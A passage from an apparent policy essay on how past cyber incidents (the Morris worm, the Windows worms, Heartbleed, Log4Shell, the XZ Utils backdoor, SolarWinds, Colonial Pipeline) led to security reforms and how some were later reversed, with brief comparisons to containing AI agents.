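The officials also understood that they had been lucky. The Pentagon's assessment team concluded that the department "did not experience a major catastrophe", partly because of the "specific nature of this virus", and recommended preparing for more destructive ones. They avoided the mistake Dillon and Tinsley found, of treating a near miss as a success, perhaps because the worm had stopped work at most of the country's major research centres. The experts who studied its code could also see what a more malicious author might have done.

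### What the auditors found

GAO's review, published in June 1989, found that the worm had caused no lasting damage. But experts told the auditors that, with a few changes, it could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks while altering them.

DARPA's technical memo was more reassuring about deliberate destruction, arguing that a properly configured operating system would have stopped the worm from destroying users' files even if Morris had wanted it to do so. The worm usually entered through a program with few privileges, so it could do "moderate damage at most", though badly configured machines were at much greater risk. This was an early example of the protection that least privilege offers. The memo also warned that even a highly secure operating system would not have stopped such a worm from spreading through errors in programs like sendmail.

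GAO identified three weaknesses. One was that no central body existed to coordinate a response. Users did not know whom to tell about the worm, and there were no emergency plans. Another was poor security at individual sites, including guessable passwords and managers who lacked the skill to install repairs.

The third was the slow repair of known flaws. More than a month after the attack, several software vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the flaws in sendmail and fingerd. Some preferred to wait for their next version, which could take six to nine months. One large vendor said that a single flaw could require about 12 different patches, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Customers were slow too. In November and December, intruders broke into Livermore and the research organisation Mitre through a flaw for which Berkeley had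 issued a patch in October. Livermore was still waiting for one vendor's version of the patch, while Mitre had installed it on many of its machines but not on the one the intruders attacked.

To deal with all three weaknesses, GAO recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of federal agencies to direct security policy for the whole Internet. The table shows the main proposals made after the worm and what became of them.

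| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| A centre to receive reports and pass on repairs | DARPA founded CERT within six weeks |
| Experts on call for emergencies | CERT had enlisted more than 100 by mid-1989 |
| Communications that would survive a network failure | Two federal agencies provided backup systems |
| Security guidance for people who manage computers | Both agencies were preparing it in mid-1989 |
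| One body to direct security policy across the Internet | The White House science office declined to create it |
| A common policy on repairing known flaws | Left to the policy body, which never came into being |

GAO later closed its recommendation as not implemented. The science office did not intend to follow it, and said that any action would depend on a bill to create a new national research network. CERT had one sponsor that could fund it and tell it to start, while the policy body needed several agencies to accept common direction. According to a DARPA official, the network's growth had depended on the flexibility of having no central management. The difference in who had to agree probably mattered more than the strength of the case for either proposal.

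Congress was considering two bills on computer viruses in 1989. Both would have punished people who deliberately spread harmful code and would have let victims sue them. As GAO described them, neither bill required vendors to make their software harder to attack.

### An international repair service

DARPA intended CERT as a prototype, and other organisations soon copied it. The US Department of Energy began setting up its own team in February 1989. That October, another worm attacked computers on a different kind of network. Experts at separate sites analysed it independently, and small errors kept them from realising they were all studying the same program. In 1990, CERT and ten other teams formed a joint system for sharing information. It became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992.

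By March 1993, FIRST had 21 member teams, five of them from outside the United States. By September 1996, it had 59, of which 17 were foreign and 23 were commercial. Korean and Japanese teams joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010.

The worm started this process, but later attacks kept it going. A Danish team formed in 1991 after two hackers in Denmark tried to break into NASA's computers. In 1992, intruders used machines at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised Australia's connection to the network, so the universities risked losing research funding if they failed to stop the attacks. The Australian government refused to pay for a response team, but the universities started one on a very small budget. These cases fit the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which repeated experience has more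 effect than a single event.

The system still had large gaps a decade after the Morris worm. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarise what was happening. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, a founder of the German team, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

More importantly, the teams repaired the network after attacks but didn't change how companies made the software on it. Early Internet standards assumed a small community whose members trusted each other. By the time the worm broke that trust, too many systems depended on those standards for anyone to revise them easily. According to Slayton and Clarke, the new organisations existed to maintain "an insecure infrastructure". CERT helped vendors fix flaws and encouraged users to take more care, but GAO noted that CERT could only make recommendations.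 Slayton and Clarke add that vendors had little reason to pay for secure design because buyers could not easily judge it, as in Anderson's market for lemons.

Responding well to attacks may even weaken a firm's incentive to prevent them. In the earlier example, a firm could buy a defence for 100 or wait. A first attack would cost it 150, which made the expected cost of waiting 75. If a response team could limit that loss to 50, the expected cost of waiting would fall to 0.3 × (50 + 100) = 45, and the firm would have even less reason to buy early. Society would still gain from the smaller loss, but it could not count on the response team to make software safer.

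### How much harm the reform required

The Morris worm was a large near miss. Safeguards failed across the country, but most sites recovered within two days and nobody lost files for good. Someone who accepts the highest cost estimate, $10 million, might call it a serious incident, but it was not a disaster on any reading. It was also a warning shot, because it showed that a more destructive worm could spread just as fast.

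The creation of CERT is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that security reform needs a disaster. It is consistent with the weaker claim that reform comes only after harm, since years of known flaws, a study of weak passwords and a false alarm had not been enough to bring it about. The worm was much harder to ignore than those warnings, though it did little more damage to files than they had.

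The case also suggests that the harm needed to prompt a reform depends on what the reform costs and who pays for it. DARPA could afford to fund CERT, a small response team, on its own, and no company had to change its products. Making software safer would have cost many vendors money. Microsoft, for example, did not overhaul its engineering until after a series of much more damaging worms in the early 2000s. Containing AI agents is usually more like making software safer, because developers have to restrict what their products can do for users. DARPA's quick founding of CERT is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would contain their agents after a similar near miss.

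## How the Windows worms changed Microsoft's engineering

Microsoft eventually accepted the kind of disruption that software vendors had resisted after the Morris worm. Between 2001 and 2004, as four worms spread through its products, it stopped normal work on Windows for two months, delayed the next version by nearly a year and changed how its programmers wrote code.

Three of the four worms, Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, exploited buffer overruns, an old type of flaw that the Morris worm had also used to get in through fingerd.

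### Code Red, Nimda and the memo

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002). It attacked Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. Microsoft had offered a patch since mid-June, as IT World Canada reported, but many customers had not installed it. The worm led the Pentagon to briefly shut down its public websites and delayed FedEx deliveries, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2001). A second worm, Nimda, followed in September.

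Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) put the worldwide cost of Code Red and its variants at $2.62 billion and that of Nimda at $635 million. These are rough estimates. The Code Red figure included the cost of cleaning infected servers, the time staff spent inspecting servers, and lost productivity.

Microsoft already had a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, that helped programmers find flaws. Its first response to the worms was to give customers tools for securing their own systems. Then, in November and December, between one and two thousand people working on .NET, a new platform for building applications, stopped their other work to look for security flaws. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told Stevenson of CODE Magazine in 2002 that the effort had gone well. In December his colleagues drew up a similar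 plan for Windows, and senior managers approved it.

Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, emailed all employees a memo on 15 January 2002 that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. He told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted (memo printed in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002). Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the top.

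In the last week of January, about four members of the security team trained 8,500 people in ten sessions. From 1 February until the end of March, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. A database recorded which developer had signed off each file. The teams behind Office, the SQL Server database and other products later paused development for one to two months each. By July, Microsoft had spent more than $100 million on the effort. Most of this was the cost of halting development, according to *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002).

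### What programmers did differently

Microsoft could find flaws in existing code during a halt, but its programmers would soon add new ones if they returned to their old habits. The company therefore turned the work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Senior executives made it mandatory in 2004, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. Lipner and Howard (2005) wrote in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that it covered any software that handled personal information, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation. A children's game that ran on its own was exempt.

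The process began with threat modelling, before anyone wrote code. For each component, the team listed what it had to protect and every way someone could reach it. They worked out what an attacker might do by each route, how likely that was, and how to prevent it. The designers of a web server, for example, might note that anyone on the Internet can send it a request of any length, so the code that reads requests needs length checks and especially careful testing. Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL, although its benefits were hard to count because it prevented flaws from being written.

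Microsoft also banned some familiar functions from new code and planned to remove them gradually from old code. Howard listed them in *How Do They Do It?*. One of them, strcpy, copies text from one place in memory to another until it reaches the end of the text, even if the destination is too small. Its replacement requires the programmer to state the size of the destination and does not write past that limit.

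Microsoft automated some of its security checks. A tool called PREfast scanned code for likely errors, and programmers had to fix any security problems it found. A required setting in the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, added a check for certain overruns. If an attacker triggered one, the program would normally stop with an error instead of running the attacker's code. Testers also used "fuzzing", feeding a program thousands of deliberately damaged files or messages to see whether it failed.

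The central security team carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before a product was finished. The team questioned the developers, rechecked bugs that they had dismissed as harmless, and, for major products, attacked the riskiest parts. Howard wrote that the review ended in a decision either to release the software or to rework parts of it. Lipner and Howard stressed that it was more than a pass-or-fail test. If it found many flaws, the earlier steps had not worked, and the developers had to go back to them instead of just fixing those flaws.

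Microsoft assumed that some flaws would survive all this, so it also changed Windows' default settings. It turned off features that most people did not need and ran many of the others with fewer privileges, so that an attacker who took one over could do less. Lipner discovered one of the new defaults when he could not copy his files into a shared folder on a test version. Other computers could now read files in a shared folder but not change them unless the owner gave permission.

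### Slammer, Blaster and the firewall

Slammer struck on 25 January 2003, a year after the memo. It infected at least 75,000 computers running Microsoft's database software and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, calculated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. The worm did nothing except copy itself, but airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. The British security firm mi2g estimated the damage at about $1 billion, according to Bekker (2003) in *Group Estimates Slammer Damage at $1 Billion*.

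Microsoft had patched the flaw six months earlier and included the patch in a large update eight days before the attack. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such fast worms had to be automatic because no administrator could react in time.

Blaster arrived on 11 August 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. It attacked Windows itself, so it reached ordinary personal computers. Braverman, a Microsoft researcher, wrote that it had spread to more computers than any earlier malicious program. mi2g put the damage at $525 million, although Redmond Channel Partner's *Sobig Damage Estimated at $5.59 Billion* (2003) called such estimates "highly subjective".

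Windows XP already included a firewall, which blocks unwanted network connections, and it would have stopped Blaster. But eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* explained that users had probably turned it off, because it interfered with their applications and was hard to configure. Service Pack 2, a free update that Microsoft (2004) announced on 6 August 2004, included a better firewall and switched it on by default. A firewall can block attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet, so it protects people who are slow to install patches.

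Thurrott's *Programming Windows* describes the update as large enough to have been sold as a new version of Windows. According to O'Reilly's *Security, Firewalls, and Service Pack 2*, the update took so much work that Microsoft delayed the next version by nearly a year.

### Evidence that it worked

Microsoft compared how many security bulletins (public notices of flaws) it issued for products developed with and without the new methods. For Windows, it counted only bulletins rated "critical" or "important".

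| Comparison | Length of each period | Bulletins without the new methods | Bulletins with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 320 days after release | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months | 7 | 1 |

The number fell by more than three-quarters in each case. Howard gave a lower figure for the SDL in general, a reduction of about 50 to 60% in security defects. Lipner and Howard reported only one bulletin in two years for the new version of IIS, the program that Code Red had attacked. The flaw was in a component that Windows did not install by default. But they called it "premature" to claim firm proof, because the numbers were small and the periods short.

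The comparisons have other weaknesses. Bulletins cover only flaws that someone has found and Microsoft has announced, so the count depends on how hard people look as well as how many flaws exist. For SQL Server and Exchange, the later period covers an older product, in which researchers may already have found the easiest flaws. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it had to rate those bulletins afterwards. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) replied to critics that the company had applied the same rules to both versions, but Microsoft was still judging its own products.

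Fewer flaws also don't guarantee fewer disasters, because a worm can spread through a single flaw. More than a year after the Windows review ended, outside researchers found the flaw that Blaster used.

A report published by The Register was less favorable to Windows. It compared Windows Server 2003 with a version of Linux, a rival operating system, using the 40 most recent patches for each. It found that 38% of the Windows patches fixed critical flaws, compared with 10% of the Linux ones. Serious flaws remained in Windows, but a percentage of recent patches can't show whether it had improved.

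Testing old and new versions in the same way avoids some of these problems. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* describes fuzzing tests by Dan Kaminsky, an outside security researcher, who found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010. These results and the bulletin counts make it likely that Microsoft's software improved substantially, though other changes over those seven years may explain some of the gain.

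### Why Microsoft acted when it did

Lipner told Stevenson that after the Code Red and Nimda worms, Microsoft first helped customers protect themselves and then asked how it could "get ahead of this". By his account, that question largely led to the company-wide commitment in Gates's memo.

But the amount of damage can't explain the timing. Computer Economics estimated that the Love Bug, a worm that spread by email in 2000, cost $8.75 billion, almost three times as much as Code Red and Nimda together. Microsoft changed its email program to block such attacks but did not halt Windows development. Customers had also been complaining about security "for quite some time", according to an analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002).

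The important difference may have been that Microsoft now stood to lose business. Companies that run websites can switch to another supplier's software. Michael Howard, a member of the security team, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the two worms made some customers reconsider IIS. A worm also shows buyers a weakness they could not have seen when they chose the product, which slightly reduces the problem in Anderson's market for lemons. Gates was also trying to sell .NET, which he hoped businesses would use to exchange information over the Internet, and he warned in his memo that people would not use it unless they trusted it.

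The $100 million Microsoft spent in early 2002 was about 4% of the estimated damage from Code Red, but most of that damage had fallen on other people. The threat of losing customers could still have made Microsoft's own expected loss large enough to justify acting early, as in the earlier example of the firm deciding whether to wait.

Some of the reform was under way before the Love Bug, as Microsoft had set up the Secure Windows Initiative in early 2000. The team reviewed code and trained programmers during the development of Windows XP, but Howard recalled that working with one group at a time "simply wasn't scalable". The .NET halt came soon after the worms, but its immediate cause was the product team's own discovery of worrying flaws, which had done no harm. Blaster's role in Service Pack 2 is also uncertain. eWeek's *XP Service Pack 2 Last Stop Till Longhorn* reported that executives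 decided to expand the update around the middle of 2003, which could have been before Blaster struck in August.

The worms therefore seem to have led Microsoft to require the whole company to use a small team's methods, much as Kingdon's account would predict. Owning the code also helped, because Gates and his chief executive, Steve Ballmer, could impose the new rules without persuading other companies. The Internet policy body that GAO proposed in 1989, by contrast, needed several agencies to agree.

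The worms cost billions of dollars, but their victims recovered, so Microsoft's reform is evidence against the claim that security must wait for a disaster. It is stronger evidence than CERT because Microsoft had to delay and change its own products. It also shows that such reform can be slow. The Morris worm had demonstrated the danger of buffer overruns in 1988, and Microsoft took three years after Code Red to make the SDL mandatory.

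The reform went less far in containing programs. In 2001, many security specialists accepted as an "immutable law" that if an attacker can run a program on your computer, it is no longer your computer. Microsoft's new methods made it harder for attackers to run programs on other people's computers, and limited what some of Windows' own services could do. They did much less to restrict a program that the user had chosen to run.

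## Money and rules after Heartbleed, SolarWinds and Log4Shell

Gates could order Microsoft's programmers to stop work on Windows, but no executive can give such an order to the volunteers who often maintain open-source software in their spare time. Companies depend on this software, which anyone may read, copy and use without paying. To make it safer, the companies that use it have to pay for the work, or governments have to set rules for the companies that sell products built on it. Flaws and attacks between 2014 and 2021 led to both, but some of the rules lasted only a few years.

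### Heartbleed and OpenSSL's budget

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between computers, including between many websites and their visitors. One feature lets a computer check that a connection is still working by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for it back. OpenSSL did not check whether the stated length was true. An attacker could send one letter, claim the message was about 64,000 letters long, and receive the letter followed by whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory. That might include passwords or the private key that protected the site.

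Researchers disclosed the flaw, which they called Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014 (Kerner, 2014). It had been in OpenSSL for two years. Thieves used it to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from Canada's tax agency, but nobody knows the total damage because ordinary server logs did not record the attacks.

When Heartbleed was disclosed, OpenSSL had 11 developers, only one of whom worked on it full-time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* The developers donated much of their time. The foundation that handled OpenSSL's contracts had received $2,000 in donations in the previous year and had never earned more than $1 million a year from consulting and support. Its president, Steve Marquess, wanted at least six full-time developers. In the week after the disclosure, the foundation received another $9,000 in donations, mostly from individuals,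 according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

The companies that relied on OpenSSL could easily have paid for more staff, but each could also wait for someone else to do it. Suppose preventing a flaw costs $1 million and the flaw would cost each of 12 companies $300,000. Preventing it would save them $3.6 million in total, but no company would pay $1 million alone to save itself $300,000, and each would do best if the other 11 paid.

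The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, got around this problem by asking the companies to commit together. On 24 April, 17 days after the disclosure, it announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other founding members promised $300,000 each, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Major tech companies back 'Heartbleed' prevention measure*. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed?* reported that the fund eventually had 19 corporate backers and almost $4 million.

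Some of the money went to two full-time OpenSSL developers; Marquess had asked for six. About a year later, the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* reported that the Initiative had also paid for the OpenSSL team's first meeting in 15 years. It said the Initiative had given grants to OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers, and to the software that keeps computers' clocks correct.

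Heartbleed therefore changed funding quickly and without a disaster. Like CERT, the Initiative cost its sponsors little and did not require them to change their own products. In *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*, the Linux Foundation promised to replace "reactive post-crisis asks" with reviews that would find needy projects before a crisis.

### Log4Shell and a $148 million plan

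In December 2021, Log4Shell, a flaw in another open-source library, showed how hard it was to find those projects. Programs written in Java use the library, Log4j, to record events such as failed logins. Log4j also treated some of the text it recorded as instructions, so the flaw resembles prompt injection. If the text contained a web address in a certain format, Log4j could fetch a program from that address and run it. An attacker only had to get a server to record such text, for example by typing it as a username.

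Log4j was part of so many products that many companies did not know whether they used it. Attackers exploited it less than experts had feared, but organisations worldwide spent weeks searching for it. Tech Newsday's *Open-source software community releases plan to boost application security* cited Log4j as the latest example of flawed code that individuals write in their own time, often without the hours or financial incentive to deal with reported problems.

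The White House called a meeting on open-source security in January 2022. At a follow-up meeting in May, the Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which had taken over the Initiative's work, presented a ten-part plan. One part would pay outside experts to review up to 200 of the most critical components every year, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security*. Another would improve the ten most important systems for building and distributing open-source software.

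VentureBeat's *How much will it cost to secure open source software?* put the cost at $147.9 million over two years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had pledged $30 million, about a fifth of the total, by the day of the announcement. Those pledges were still more than seven times the size of the fund set up after Heartbleed. But pledges may not be paid in full, and money that a foundation does spend may not reach the maintainers who most need help.

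### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools, comes with most versions of Linux. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In June 2022, less than a month after OpenSSF presented its plan, he told impatient users that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had little capacity to work on it. Some of those users were probably fake accounts that an attacker had created to pressure him. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending him helpful patches since 2021, and Collin gradually let this person share control of the project.

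In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on other people's computers through OpenSSH. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it largely by luck, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached the standard versions of most Linux systems.

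The Core Infrastructure Initiative had funded OpenSSH, a well-known program, ten years earlier. But the attacker didn't need to change OpenSSH, because several Linux distributors had connected it to another component that loaded code from XZ Utils, an obscure program.

Two years after industry and government had agreed on the problem, help had not reached Collin, an exhausted volunteer who alone maintained software installed on millions of machines. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how many other maintainers the funding reached. More code reviews might not have been enough either, because Collin needed someone to share the work, which the attacker offered to do unpaid.

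### SolarWinds and the order of May 2021

Prompt updates would have protected customers from Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, but the SolarWinds attack, which investigators discovered in December 2020, spread through updates. Russian intelligence officers had broken into the system that the American company SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network management software. They added malicious code to Orion's official updates, which about 18,000 customers installed. The attackers then chose their real targets, which included nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

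President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown began. The White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) cited the shutdown, SolarWinds, and an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. The order had 115 provisions, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), so officials must have drafted most of it before the pipeline closed. As Kingdon would expect, they had a solution ready when the crisis came. The White House admitted that insecure software was "a long-standing, well-known problem".

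The order (Federal Register, 2021) directed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidance on developing software securely. Some of the practices addressed the SolarWinds attack directly, such as keeping the systems on which companies build software separate from others and tracking where each piece of code came from. The order also called for guidance on least privilege for critical software, which was the closest it came to containment.

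NIST's guidance was also to cover software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. A company with such lists for all its software could have found out within minutes which programs contained Log4j. The order came seven months before Log4Shell, but too few companies had the lists by then for them to help much.

The government could not order every software company to follow this guidance, but it could refuse to buy from those that did not. In 2022 and 2023, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain an attestation from each supplier stating that it had followed NIST's guidance in developing its software, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The standard attestation process took effect across the government in 2024, more than three years after investigators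 discovered the SolarWinds attack.

Attestations partly addressed Anderson's market for lemons, because the government, a very large buyer, was now asking sellers about something ordinary customers could not see. But the sellers vouched for themselves, without even the hired laboratory that the Common Criteria required. A careless company now had reason to worry about making false statements to the government, but buyers could not tell from an attestation which companies were careless.

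### Colonial Pipeline and the regulators

Pipeline operators faced stricter rules than software suppliers, and much sooner. In May 2021, the criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. For a week, the company shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline serving the East Coast. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) called the attack a "galvanizing event" that sped up regulation across several agencies.

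The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been able to regulate pipeline security since 2007. It had chosen to publish voluntary guidelines instead, despite several calls for mandatory standards, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. The Congressional Research Service says TSA did not track whether companies followed the guidelines.

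On 27 May, less than three weeks after the shutdown began, TSA used its emergency powers to issue a directive requiring operators of critical pipelines to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and look for weaknesses in their systems. A second directive in July ordered them to adopt specific defences. Operators objected, and TSA had to make the rules more flexible, as The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines* reported. TSA has since issued more than 20 directives for pipelines and railways.

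Emergency directives are temporary, so TSA has had to keep renewing them. In November 2024, it proposed a permanent rule that would cover 115 pipeline systems and 178 railway, transit and bus operators and cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. By June 2026, more than five years after the attack, TSA had not finished the rule.

In 2022 Congress also passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) linked the law to concerns after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. Companies do not have to report until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. Under the version CISA proposed in 2024, about 316,000 organisations would have to report. CISA missed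 its legal deadline of October 2025, and companies were still waiting for the rule in late September 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *US*.

The Coast Guard did finish its rule, which covers ships, ports and offshore facilities. It published the rule on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the duty to report incidents began that July. The rule applies only to organisations that already had to file security plans with the Coast Guard. TSA and CISA had to cover many companies that had never faced such requirements, which probably helps explain why they took longer.

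### The board that investigated breaches

Executive Order 14028 also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its officials and private experts would investigate major incidents and recommend changes. The order told the Board to begin with SolarWinds, but the Board never investigated the breach. Experts told ProPublica that the reasons were unclear (*Cyber Safety Board Never Investigated SolarWinds Breach*). ProPublica had found that Microsoft knew for years about a flaw that the attackers later used and had refused to fix it, so a full public investigation would have embarrassed one of the government's main suppliers.

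The Board's first members took their seats in February 2022. They completed three reviews, on Log4j, a hacking group called Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials. In the last, published in April 2024, the Board blamed the intrusion on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). This finding suggests that Microsoft's habits had slipped in the two decades since Gates's memo, and that even a reform built into a company's daily work can weaken.

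Hanson also noted that the Board could not compel anyone to give evidence and could review only the incidents that the president or certain senior officials assigned to it. Unlike the crash investigators it was modelled on, it had no permanent staff or legal powers.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* reported that the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". This reason applied to every committee and did not address the quality of the Board's work. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, later objected more specifically that nothing prevented members from having conflicts of interest. Members from the private sector could end up investigating a competitor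 or a customer.

A dismissed member told Axios that the Board had needed a few years to settle how it ran investigations (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member expected any replacements to have to start again. A former official who helped set up the Board noted in Lawfare that the administration had kept the order that created it. By November 2026, however, the administration had still not appointed anyone. That month, several large computer failures occurred within days of each other, including one that led to a halt in flight departures across the United States, and the organisations involved largely investigated themselves.

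Members of Congress have proposed two replacements that would cover AI as well as cybersecurity, and one would have the power to demand evidence. Supporters would have to reintroduce either bill if Congress does not pass it before its session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Breaches that changed little

The Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, when it lost its members. The breach was serious because the intruders could spy on the calls and messages of politicians and officials, yet it has produced little lasting reform. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it reversed the ruling that November under a new chairman. In September 2026, nearly two years after the breach became public, two leading senators introduced a bill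 on telecommunications security. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reported that the bill would create a group to write voluntary standards, roughly what pipeline operators had before 2021.

The Colonial Pipeline attack was more visible to the public than Salt Typhoon. Drivers on the East Coast queued for petrol while the pipeline was closed, whereas Salt Typhoon's victims could still make calls, and most would never learn whether anyone had listened. Salt Typhoon did the most harm to national security, so the telephone companies had little to lose by waiting to secure their networks. Few customers were likely to leave, since they could not tell which rival was safer.

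But public attention isn't enough either. In 2017, thieves used a flaw in an open-source program to steal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. A patch for the flaw had been available for two months. The theft was front-page news, and Equifax later agreed to pay up to $700 million in a settlement. Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files, but did not pass a general law requiring companies to protect personal data. Equifax's customers were banks and other lenders, which had lost nothing. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with the company, so they couldn't threaten to switch to a competitor, as Microsoft's customers could with its web server.

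### How the attestation rule ended

Four days before leaving office, Biden signed another order that would have made attestations stricter and written them into federal purchasing rules. Trump removed those parts in June 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and argued that individual agencies were better placed to make technical decisions.

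The existing requirement lasted another seven months. On 23 January 2026, the budget director, Russell Vought, cancelled it in a four-paragraph memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He repeated the complaint about burdensome accounting and added that the old policy had ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements that suited their risks. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and decide how to check that both are safe. They may ask suppliers for attestations or bills of materials but no longer have to.

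Steve Lipner, who had helped run Microsoft's security overhaul and now heads the industry association SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's standards already. His main concern had been that the form covered only some of them. But his argument applies best to large companies. A small supplier without such a programme would have had to build one or lose its government customers, which may have made the requirement both useful and unpopular.

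Vought fairly called the policy "unproven", but the government-wide process had existed for less than two years, which was hardly enough time to show results. Its effect would also have been harder to measure than that of Microsoft's reform, because Microsoft could compare its own security bulletins from before and after, while the effect of attestations would have been spread over thousands of products from many companies.

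NIST's guidance on secure development remained in place after the requirement to follow it ended. The same June 2025 order that removed the attestation plans directed NIST to update the guidance and work with industry on showing companies how to apply it, according to the Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025).

### What was left by late 2026

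| Measure | Whom it covered | What it required | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier attestations | Companies selling software to federal agencies | A statement that they followed secure development practices | Optional for agencies since January 2026 |
| Software bills of materials | The same companies | A list of the components in each product | Agencies may ask for one |
| Pipeline directives | Operators of critical pipelines | A coordinator, incident reports and specific defences | Temporary but repeatedly renewed; permanent rule unfinished in June 2026 |
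| Incident-reporting law | About 316,000 organisations, as proposed | Reports within 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments | Passed in 2022; rule unfinished in late September 2026 |
| Coast Guard rule | Ships, ports and offshore facilities | Incident reports, training and security plans | In force since July 2025, with final deadlines in July 2027 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Organisations that agreed to help | Nothing compulsory | No members in November 2026 |

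An early count of reforms can be misleading. In 2024, GAO found that agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 leadership and oversight requirements in Executive Order 14028. GAO was checking whether officials had carried out their instructions, such as issuing guidance or setting up the Board. Within two years, the Board was empty and the attestation requirement was gone.

The measures officials could adopt fastest were often the easiest to reverse. A president can sign an order within days of an attack, and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. A law or finished regulation is much harder to undo, but it takes years to write. By then the attack is no longer news, while the companies that would have to pay for the rule still have strong reason to oppose it. CISA's reporting rule has been stuck at this stage since 2024. Rosenzweig (2026) pointed out in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the agency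 has also had no permanent leader since January 2025.

None of these reforms needed a disaster to begin. Heartbleed, SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown were serious incidents at most, and the first responses came between 17 days and five months later. When a reform works, nobody can point to the attacks it prevented, but suppliers can add up what they spent on paperwork. Any requirement without a clear record of results is therefore vulnerable to officials who want to save money.

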